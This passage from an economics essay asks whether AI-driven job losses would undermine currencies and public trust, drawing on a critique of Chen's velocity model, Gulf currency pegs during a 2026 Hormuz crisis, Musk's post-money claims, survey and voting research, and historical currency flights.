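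- **Central-bank purchases.** When the Federal Reserve buys a bond from an investment fund, the fund receives a new bank deposit. M2 grows, but nobody has to buy any more goods.
- **Fear.** People hold more deposits in a crisis. Anderson, Bordo and Duca, in *Money and Velocity During Financial Crises* (2017), found that changes in perceived risk and in the cost of investing in funds help to explain M2 velocity since 1929.

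During the pandemic, M2 grew by about 40% in two years as the government sent out payments and the Federal Reserve bought bonds, and velocity dropped to about 1.1. Velocity then recovered to 1.41 by 2025 while the labour share fell, which is the opposite of what Chen's formula predicts.

When people lose faith in a currency, they hurry to spend it and velocity rises, so lower velocity would not mean that they had lost faith in money. If the labour share fell from 56% to 46%, as in Citrini's memo, velocity in Chen's formula would drop by 13%. With the same output and stock of money, prices would also fall by 13%, and a dollar would buy about 15% more.

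Chen also tries to prove that rapid AI progress can push an economy past a tipping point into a spiral of layoffs. In the proof, a disturbance dies out if a quantity λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. As printed, λ is negative when

*d* × *f′* + *β* × *c̄* > *ρ′*

The left side combines how quickly firms replace workers (*d* × *f′*) with the feedback through workers' lost spending (*β* × *c̄*). The right side measures how quickly new tasks appear. Taken literally, the condition means the economy is stable when displacement is stronger than the creation of new tasks. The accompanying text states the reverse, which makes far more sense, so this could be a sign error.

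Correcting the sign would not fix the rest of the proof, because Chen's formula for the tipping point does not follow from setting λ to zero. With the paper's own parameter values, the formula puts the tipping point at AI capability growth of about 44% a year, but Chen describes a simulation with 40% growth as already explosive. The main text therefore does not establish that a tipping point exists or where it lies.

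Chen ran 2,000 simulations with different parameters. In the middle case, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14% of the runs, demand fell short by more than 30%. That 14% is not a useful estimate of the risk if the equations behind the spiral are wrong.

In November 2026, a study by Meng and Chen of how many job losses the employment data can rule out replaced Chen's paper under the same entry in an online archive. This was not a retraction of the argument about velocity, but old references to that argument now lead to the study of job losses.

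### Currencies in countries that hardly tax wages

The six countries of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) are a real-world test of whether a currency needs taxes on wages. None has a personal income tax in force. In 2023 their non-oil tax revenue ranged from 1% of GDP in Kuwait to 9% in Saudi Arabia, mostly from imports and consumption, according to PwC's *GCC economies are broadening their tax bases*. Saudi Arabia has nonetheless kept the riyal at 3.75 to the dollar since 1986.

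Gulf governments rely on oil income where other governments rely on wage taxes. In *Economic Prospects and Policy Priorities for the GCC Countries*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected in 2023 that the region's budgets would still have a deficit of 24% of GDP in 2028, excluding oil revenue and interest payments. Under the fiscal theory, oil revenue therefore supplies the surpluses that support the value of money.

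Saudi Arabia pegs its currency to the dollar, which means its central bank promises to exchange riyals for dollars at a fixed rate. When people sell riyals, the bank gives them dollars from its reserves and takes the riyals out of circulation, which makes riyals scarcer. The promise is credible as long as the bank has enough dollars. To maintain the peg, the country gives up most control over its own interest rates. ICAEW, the British accountants' institute, expects Gulf central banks to follow the US Federal Reserve if the Fed raises rates again in December.

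War tested these arrangements in 2026. After fighting with Iran began on 28 February, traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, came close to a standstill, as the IMF (2026) reported in April. Most of the region coped well, according to Njiraini (2026), in *Gulf States Prove Resilient in the Face of US-Iran Conflict*. Gulf states exported less oil, but its price rose from an average of $66 a barrel in January to over $100 in September. Bahrain fared much worse, as bne IntelliNews' *Bahrain faces devaluation or default risk from Hormuz closure* (2026) describes:

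| | Saudi Arabia | United Arab Emirates | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | None | None | None |
| Central-bank reserves | $475 billion in January, $485 billion in August | $254 billion in June | $6 billion in March, just over $2 billion in June |
| Export route that avoids the strait | Pipeline to the Red Sea | Pipeline to the Gulf of Oman | None |

Bahrain's public debt reached almost 150% of GDP in 2025, and its sovereign wealth fund holds only about $18 billion, much of it in assets that are hard to sell. In August the research firm Capital Economics warned that Bahrain might have to devalue its currency or default without outside help. The firm thought Saudi Arabia or the Emirates would probably step in, partly because a devaluation would make investors doubt other currency pegs. By late October new support from Bahrain's neighbours seemed close, according to المشيخص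 (2026), in *دعم خليجي” قريب للبحرين.. ما أهميته الآن؟*. MEED's *Bahrain creaks under the strain of war* (2026) reported that pressure on the country was still growing in November.

Export income, reserves and debt explain much better why one currency was in danger and the other two were not. Untaxed salaries cannot explain the difference, because all three countries have them.

Even strong countries worried about running short of dollars. Fortune (2026) reported that the central bank of the Emirates suggested a swap line to American officials in April, even though it had $270 billion in reserves. A swap line lets one central bank borrow another's currency in exchange for its own. Axios' *Why Gulf countries are seeking dollar help* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary told senators many other Gulf allies had asked for one too.

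The comparison between the Gulf states and an AI economy fails in two ways. Gulf governments own most of the oil and receive the income directly, whereas private shareholders own the AI companies, so a government has to pass and enforce a tax to get a share. Gulf currencies also get their stability from being pegged to the dollar. The United States has no stronger currency to peg to, so the Gulf's experience cannot show what would keep the dollar stable.

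Millions of foreign workers in the Gulf also earn wages, and many citizens have government jobs funded by oil. The Gulf therefore shows that a currency can keep its value without taxes on wages, but not that it could do so without wage earners. Even oil wealth does not remove the need for a sound budget. In 2025 the IMF judged that Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Saudi Arabia would eventually have to improve their budget balances by 6% to 18% of non-oil GDP to leave enough for later generations.

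Countries that lose out from AI may resemble Bahrain more than Saudi Arabia. In Citrini's scenario, the rupee falls because India loses software exports, much as Bahrain lost export income when the strait closed. A currency can fall this way even if AI has replaced few workers who serve customers at home.

### Whether abundance would make money irrelevant

In an interview with *The Economist*, Elon Musk predicted that AI and robots would produce so much by 2036 that money would not matter (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). He reasoned that people want money only for goods and services, and that machines will make more of both than anyone can consume. He had previously called wages "a database for labor allocation" that such an economy would no longer need. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted his guess that money "will stop being relevant" if AI and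 robotics keep improving for long enough.

Musk expects prices to fall on the way there because he thinks output will grow faster than the money supply, Fortune (2026) reported in June. That step is plausible, but falling prices make each dollar more valuable. If output rises tenfold while the stock of money and its velocity stay the same, prices fall by 90% and a dollar buys ten times as much. People would have more reason to hold dollars, and those with fixed mortgages would badly need them to make their payments. A central bank could also prevent this by creating more money.

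Money would become irrelevant only if people could take whatever they wanted without leaving less for others. That may happen for some goods. Many people already read news and send messages without paying for each one. It cannot happen for everything, because however many houses robots build, they cannot add more plots beside the same lake. If fifty families want one plot, somebody has to choose among them by auction, lottery, queue or official decision. Even after a lottery, the winner might prefer to trade the plot for something else, which would give it a price again.

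Energy and computing would stay scarce because people and companies can keep finding uses for more of them. A research team with twice as much computing power can test twice as many drugs or train a larger AI system.

Money also helps allocate materials, which Musk's description of it as a tool for allocating labour leaves out. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that people learn from prices how scarce materials are. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users economise, though most of them never hear about the mine. Even if no human worked, society would still need some way to decide who gets the tin.

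A very capable AI might make those decisions without markets, but it would still need something like prices. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich discovered in 1939 that solving a planning problem also produces a value for each scarce resource. Suppose a planner has 100 megawatts to divide between a hospital and a data centre. To divide them well, the planner must know what one more megawatt would achieve in each place. That value works as a price inside the calculation, even though nobody pays it. Abundance and good planning could therefore reduce the role of cash and bank accounts, but planners would still need to compare uses of scarce things.

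Musk seems to accept part of this. Business Today's *Could AI make money irrelevant?* (2026) reports his suggestion that mass and energy could replace dollars. That would be a new currency, probably a less stable one. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a $30 haircut costs 300 kilowatt-hours. If cheaper solar panels halve the price of electricity, the same haircut costs 600. Progress in energy production would cause inflation for anyone with savings in kilowatt-hours, whereas a central bank can at least try to keep the dollar's value steady.

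Vinod Khosla, another technology investor, agreed with Musk that money might not matter by 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". In an earlier essay, he had warned that AI could enrich a small elite and leave everyone else economically insecure. Money would still matter a great deal to those people, because even if a dollar bought ten times as much, they would need a way to get one.

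## Public trust in markets and money

Khosla's condition that politics has to permit abundance depends partly on trust. People can trust markets, government and money separately, and can lose trust in one while keeping it in the others. A laid-off accountant might think the labour market treated her unfairly and expect nothing from Congress, but still keep her savings in dollars.

| What people trust | How researchers measure it | Why the measure can mislead |
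|---|---|---|
| Money will hold its value | Surveys of expected inflation, bond yields, savings held in foreign currency or gold | Bond yields also reflect how nervous investors are |
| Markets are fair | Surveys about business and capitalism, share ownership | People without savings cannot buy shares, whatever they think of them |
| Institutions will keep to the rules | Surveys of confidence in governments, courts and banks, and votes | A vote against the government can show faith in elections |

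Bond yields provide a daily measure of trust in money. If an ordinary ten-year government bond yields 4.3% and one that compensates for inflation yields 1.9%, investors expect inflation of roughly 2.4% a year. In currency flight, the extreme loss of this trust, people exchange their money for foreign currency, gold or goods almost as soon as they receive it.

### Trust in the fairness of markets

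Survey results on trust in markets depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a Gallup poll of August 2025, 54% of Americans had a positive view of capitalism, down from 60% in 2021. But 81% had a positive view of free enterprise and 95% of small business, compared with 37% for big business. Many people who dislike large companies evidently do not object to markets themselves.

Share ownership is a useful check on surveys because people put their own money at risk. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2008), in *Trusting the Stock Market*, define distrust as the probability *p* that an investor gives to being cheated, for instance by managers who falsify the accounts. Suppose shares return 12% a year on average, safe bonds return 5%, and an investor who is cheated loses everything. Shares are then worth buying only if

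(1 − *p*) × 1.12 > 1.05

An investor who thinks the risk of being cheated is above 6.25% will buy no shares, even if she knows how well they have done in the past.

In 2003 Guiso and colleagues asked 1,943 Dutch households whether most people can be trusted. Those who said yes were more likely to own shares. The gap was half the average ownership rate, so if 20% of people owned shares, it would be ten percentage points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for attitudes to risk and general optimism, but other differences between trusting and less trusting people could still explain part of it.

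Wealth affects share ownership even more than trust does. In 1998, 87% of the wealthiest quarter of American households owned shares, directly or through funds and pensions, compared with 4% of the poorest quarter. If AI caused mass layoffs, share ownership could fall simply because people sold their shares to pay bills.

Share ownership also measures only whether people expect honest treatment. A programmer who loses her job to AI may think this is deeply unjust and still buy shares in the company that made the AI, because she trusts its financial accounts. Share ownership could therefore rise even as fewer people think markets are fair.

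### Job losses, confidence and votes

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers studied how unemployment affects confidence in institutions in *Trust in Public Institutions over the Business Cycle* (2011). They made three comparisons:

- **Over time in the United States,** confidence tended to fall when unemployment rose.
- **Between countries,** those where unemployment rose most in the recession after 2007 lost the most confidence, especially in government and finance.
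- **Between American states,** rising unemployment had similar effects, but they were much smaller.

Job losses alone don't seem to destroy trust, since the states that lost the most jobs showed no clear sign of this. A national slump also brings bank rescues, falling share prices and months of alarming news, which people see wherever they live. These probably account for much of the lost confidence. Confidence also tends to return when jobs do, but it might not if AI displaced people permanently.

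People can express distrust through their votes. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, studied elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They estimated each district's exposure to industrial robots from the industries it already had and how quickly those industries bought robots. To rule out local booms as the cause of both robot purchases and votes, they predicted each country's purchases from those of other countries. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the radical-right vote share by 1.8 percentage points, against an average of 5.7%.

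They also estimated how exposed each person was to robots, using age, sex, education and the jobs that similar people in the region used to do. This method includes people who never got a factory job because a robot had taken it. More exposed people were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. In the published version, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three economists worked. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) report in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* that the result holds after adjusting for hostility to immigrants and fear of losing status.

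Left-wing parties, which usually promise more redistribution, gained no support from the spread of robots. Anelli and colleagues suggest that voters no longer found such promises credible, and that automation had weakened the trade unions that used to connect factory workers with the left. This gives reason to doubt that displaced workers will vote for a basic income or higher taxes on capital.

Chinese imports had similar effects in the United States. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, compared places at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure to them. Between 2000 and 2008, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.9 percentage points more in the more exposed places. By 2016, the more exposed congressional districts were 13 percentage points more likely to have elected a conservative Republican. The party's total vote there had hardly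 changed, but it won more seats by doing better in close races. In counties where non-Hispanic white people were a minority, liberal Democrats gained instead. Moderates lost ground in both kinds of place. The estimates are imprecise, and Autor and colleagues describe the evidence of a political realignment as strong but not definitive.

Robots and imports mostly displaced people without degrees, so these results may not carry over to lawyers and programmers. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* (2025) partly addresses this gap by linking graduates' fears about technology to their choice of party, including support for right-wing populists. But graduates tend to hold more liberal social views, which could lead many of them to other parties.

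### What people believe about AI and jobs

Beliefs about AI may affect trust before AI has taken many jobs. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy*, analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created, and those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy. To test whether the belief caused the dissatisfaction, the researchers ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Participants who read that AI would replace workers reported less trust in democracy, and less willingness to get involved in political decisions about AI, than those who read that it would create work.

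The experiments compared bad news with good news, so the good news may have caused some of the gap by raising trust. Reading about a possible future is also very different from losing a job. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports the researchers' hope that better communication could limit the damage by telling people that democratic choices can still shape how AI affects work. This message could help if governments make such choices. If jobs disappeared anyway, people who had believed it might trust their governments even less.

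Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether politicians could turn these fears into a movement. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who saw no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Other participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictional politician. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points.

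Getting people to act was much harder. Across the sample, 43% said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% signed one. Of those, 52% chose a petition that asked the government both to promote the technology and to protect workers. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign anything. The statements most affected people who had started with the opposite view, so they brought opinions closer together. Battiston and colleagues think this may explain why political parties had mostly ignored the subject. Since then, some politicians, including Ro Khanna, have taken it up, and AI has become far more capable.

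People who distrust AI often ask for new rules. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 and sorted them by what they thought AI would do to companies, customers and workers:

| Group | Share | What they expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies profit, while workers lose jobs and customers get worse products at higher prices |
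| Complementers | 33.5% | Workers become better at their jobs and products improve, though hiring may fall |
| Uncertains | 17% | They do not know |
| Skeptics | 12% | Little change |

Substituters were more likely than Complementers to favour taxing AI, regulating it and reducing immigration, and less likely to favour retraining. They were also more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in the United States, but for the left-wing New Democratic Party in Canada, so the same fear of AI can help very different parties.

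### A future without most jobs

Ramamurti, in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, published the most direct evidence on what Americans would think of an economy without wages. Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House economic adviser, was reporting the 12,000-person survey already mentioned, in which public jobs were more popular than cash payments. The polling firm Blue Rose Research ran it in 2025. The pollsters asked people to imagine that robots could do almost any job better and more cheaply than humans, so that most people would not have traditional jobs. Dynan and colleagues give the full results:

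| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Would this be a good thing? | Mostly bad 67%, mostly good 21%, not sure 13% |
| How should people get an income? | Public job programme 39%, universal monthly payment 31%, no general help from the government 6%, not sure 24% |

The wording may have increased the first majority. The answer "mostly a bad thing" included the reason that people need jobs for purpose and dignity, so anyone who agreed with the reason was likely to choose that answer. But the result was similar across ages, races and levels of education, and even among young people fewer than 30% thought such a future mostly good.

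The preference for public jobs is less decisive, since support fell well short of a majority and almost a quarter of people had no opinion. People who had voted for both Joe Biden and Kamala Harris leaned towards the universal payment, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred the job programme.

Far more people agreed that the government should do something. Only 6% wanted it to provide no general help, and 70% chose either jobs or cash. When the pollsters asked who should own the robots and AI systems, the most popular answer was every citizen, in equal shares. Even among Trump voters, shared ownership was more popular than private ownership. These answers suggest that most Americans would not accept an economy in which a few owners received nearly all the income, but not that people would stop using markets or dollars.

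Some voters expect human work to survive. In Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026), nearly 1,000 people described in their own words how people should earn a living and find purpose if AI kept taking over more work. Many named skilled trades, or care and other work that depends on human contact. Only some questioned whether people should have to earn their income at all.

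### Whether wages make markets seem fair

The idea that markets need wages to seem fair rests on the older idea that people deserve to be paid for what they contribute. The American economist John Bates Clark gave this older idea an economic form in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), where he argued that competition leads employers to pay workers what their work adds to output. Suppose a bakery with four bakers earns $800 a day after paying for ingredients, and would earn $950 with a fifth. The fifth baker adds $150 a day, so competing bakeries will bid her daily wage up to about that amount.

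The argument about AI then runs as follows:

1. People accept unequal incomes more readily if they think the incomes reflect what each person contributes.
2. For most people, a wage is the main evidence that they contribute.
3. If AI did most of the work, most income would go to owners, whether or not they did anything themselves.
4. People would then see the distribution of income as arbitrary and stop accepting it.

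Good experimental evidence supports the first step. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (2020), Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden asked Americans and Norwegians to decide how to divide pay between two workers. In both countries, people accepted much more inequality if the better-paid worker had been more productive than if she had simply been lucky.

The last step is less certain, because Clark's rule can still be applied after automation. If a machine can do the fifth baker's work for $20 a day, employing her is worth only $20 to the bakery, although she works as hard as before. Under the rule, the rest goes to whoever owns the machine. People who believe in pay for contribution could accept that result, or they could decide that effort deserves a reward whatever a machine costs. The popularity of equal ownership in Ramamurti's survey suggests that many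 would not accept that result.

Some defenders of markets never relied on Clark's argument. Friedrich Hayek wrote in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976) that markets pay people according to the value of their services to others, which depends on luck as well as merit. But he worried that people might not tolerate the resulting inequality unless they believed, partly wrongly, that markets reward the deserving.

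People already accept a lot of income that its recipients did not work for, most clearly inheritance. Fewer than one in 500 American estates pays the federal estate tax, yet the tax has long been unpopular. Some of that tolerance comes from not knowing how few families pay it. *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues, 2015) found that support for the tax more than doubled when people were told. Most people who inherit nothing can also still earn a salary, and they might be much less tolerant of inheritance if it were the only way to become well off.

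Pensioners also live without wages, and most people think they have earned their pensions. Dynan and colleagues cite a German study by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb that suggests another reason why retirement is acceptable. People who had been unemployed for a long time became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, whereas people who retired from a job did not. The unemployed still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one any more. If AI made it normal to stop work at 50, people might see an income without work as respectable at that age too.

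But people can value work for more than respectability. Dynan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hussam and others in a refugee camp, where work improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone did. Two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

People who think markets are unfair usually try to change the rules rather than abandon markets. Unemployment reached about a quarter of the American workforce in 1933, and voters backed governments that introduced deposit insurance, a stock market regulator and Social Security but left companies in private hands. The European voters exposed to robots likewise turned to parties that promised protection, and Borwein's Substituters wanted taxes and regulation. Such reforms depend on elections that still influence policy, and displaced workers could no longer back up their votes with strikes.

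The most serious warning comes from Germany, where about six million people were registered as unemployed in early 1932. That July the Nazi party won 37% of the vote, and within a year Germany was a dictatorship. Unemployment was only one of the causes, but the case shows that losing trust in institutions can be much worse than losing trust in money. Germans went on using the Reichsmark, and most companies remained private.

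### What makes people abandon a currency

Someone who loses her job has no reason to get rid of her dollars. If prices rise by 2% a year, $1,000 in cash loses less than $2 of its purchasing power in a month, and without a salary she needs the cash more. In a classic 1956 study, the economist Phillip Cagan defined hyperinflation as starting when prices rise by 50% a month. At that rate, $1,000 loses a third of its purchasing power in a month, and people want to spend it immediately, whether or not they have a job.

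The four inflations that Sargent studied were typical. When Peter Bernholz reviewed history's hyperinflations in *Monetary Regimes and Inflation* (2003), he found the same cause, deficits paid for with new money. Individual cases also show how loosely unemployment and currency flight are connected:

| Country | Unemployment | What came before the loss of trust | What people did with their money |
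|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1922–23 | Under 2% of trade-union members in 1922 | War debts, reparations, and deficits paid for with new money | Abandoned the mark for goods and foreign currency |
| United States, 1929–33 | About 25% in 1933 | Falling spending and bank failures | Withdrew deposits as cash, and later gold, while prices fell by a quarter |
| Argentina, 2001–02 | 18% in late 2001 | A long recession, heavy public debt and a doubtful promise to exchange each peso for a dollar | Rushed to withdraw pesos and buy dollars |
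| Zimbabwe, 2007–08 | Very high, but estimates vary widely | A collapse in farm output, and public spending paid for with new money | Switched to US dollars and South African rand |
| Greece, 2010–15 | 27% in 2013 | A public debt crisis and fear of leaving the euro | Withdrew about half of all bank deposits, but hoarded the euros |
| Turkey, 2021–22 | Fell from 12% to about 10% | Interest-rate cuts while inflation was rising | Moved savings into dollars, euros and gold |
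| South Africa, 2009–25 | Rose from about 23% to over 30% | No flight occurred | Kept using the rand, with inflation averaging about 5% |

Germany and Turkey show that people can flee a currency when jobs are plentiful. German unemployment rose steeply at the end of 1923, but by then people had been abandoning the mark for more than a year. South Africa is the best evidence that people can keep using a currency when jobs are scarce. It is one of the world's most unequal societies, and for well over a decade between a quarter and a third of its workforce has been looking for work, yet its people still save and trade in rand. Its central bank has kept inflation fairly low, and the government has never paid its bills by printing money on Zimbabwe's scale.

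Greeks and Americans distrusted their banks more than their currency. Greeks who withdrew euros in 2015 wanted to keep the euro and feared that the government would convert their deposits into a weaker new currency. In the United States, most people who emptied their accounts wanted dollar notes. But savers who withdrew gold in early 1933 were fleeing the dollar itself. They expected the incoming president, Franklin Roosevelt, to reduce its value in gold, which he did within a year.

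Argentina's 2001 crisis is the closest example of a flight from a currency caused by unemployment. It did not follow inflation, as prices were falling slightly that year. Years of recession and job losses had reduced tax revenue and made further spending cuts politically impossible, so savers stopped believing that the government could keep exchanging pesos for dollars one for one. Many also remembered the hyperinflation of 1989. The government restricted withdrawals in December 2001, riots followed, and the president resigned. By the middle of 2002, the peso had lost about 70% of its value in dollars.

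Job losses from AI could threaten a currency if they left a government unable to pay its debts or maintain a fixed exchange rate. The United States does not fix its exchange rate, so the main danger to the dollar would be inflation.
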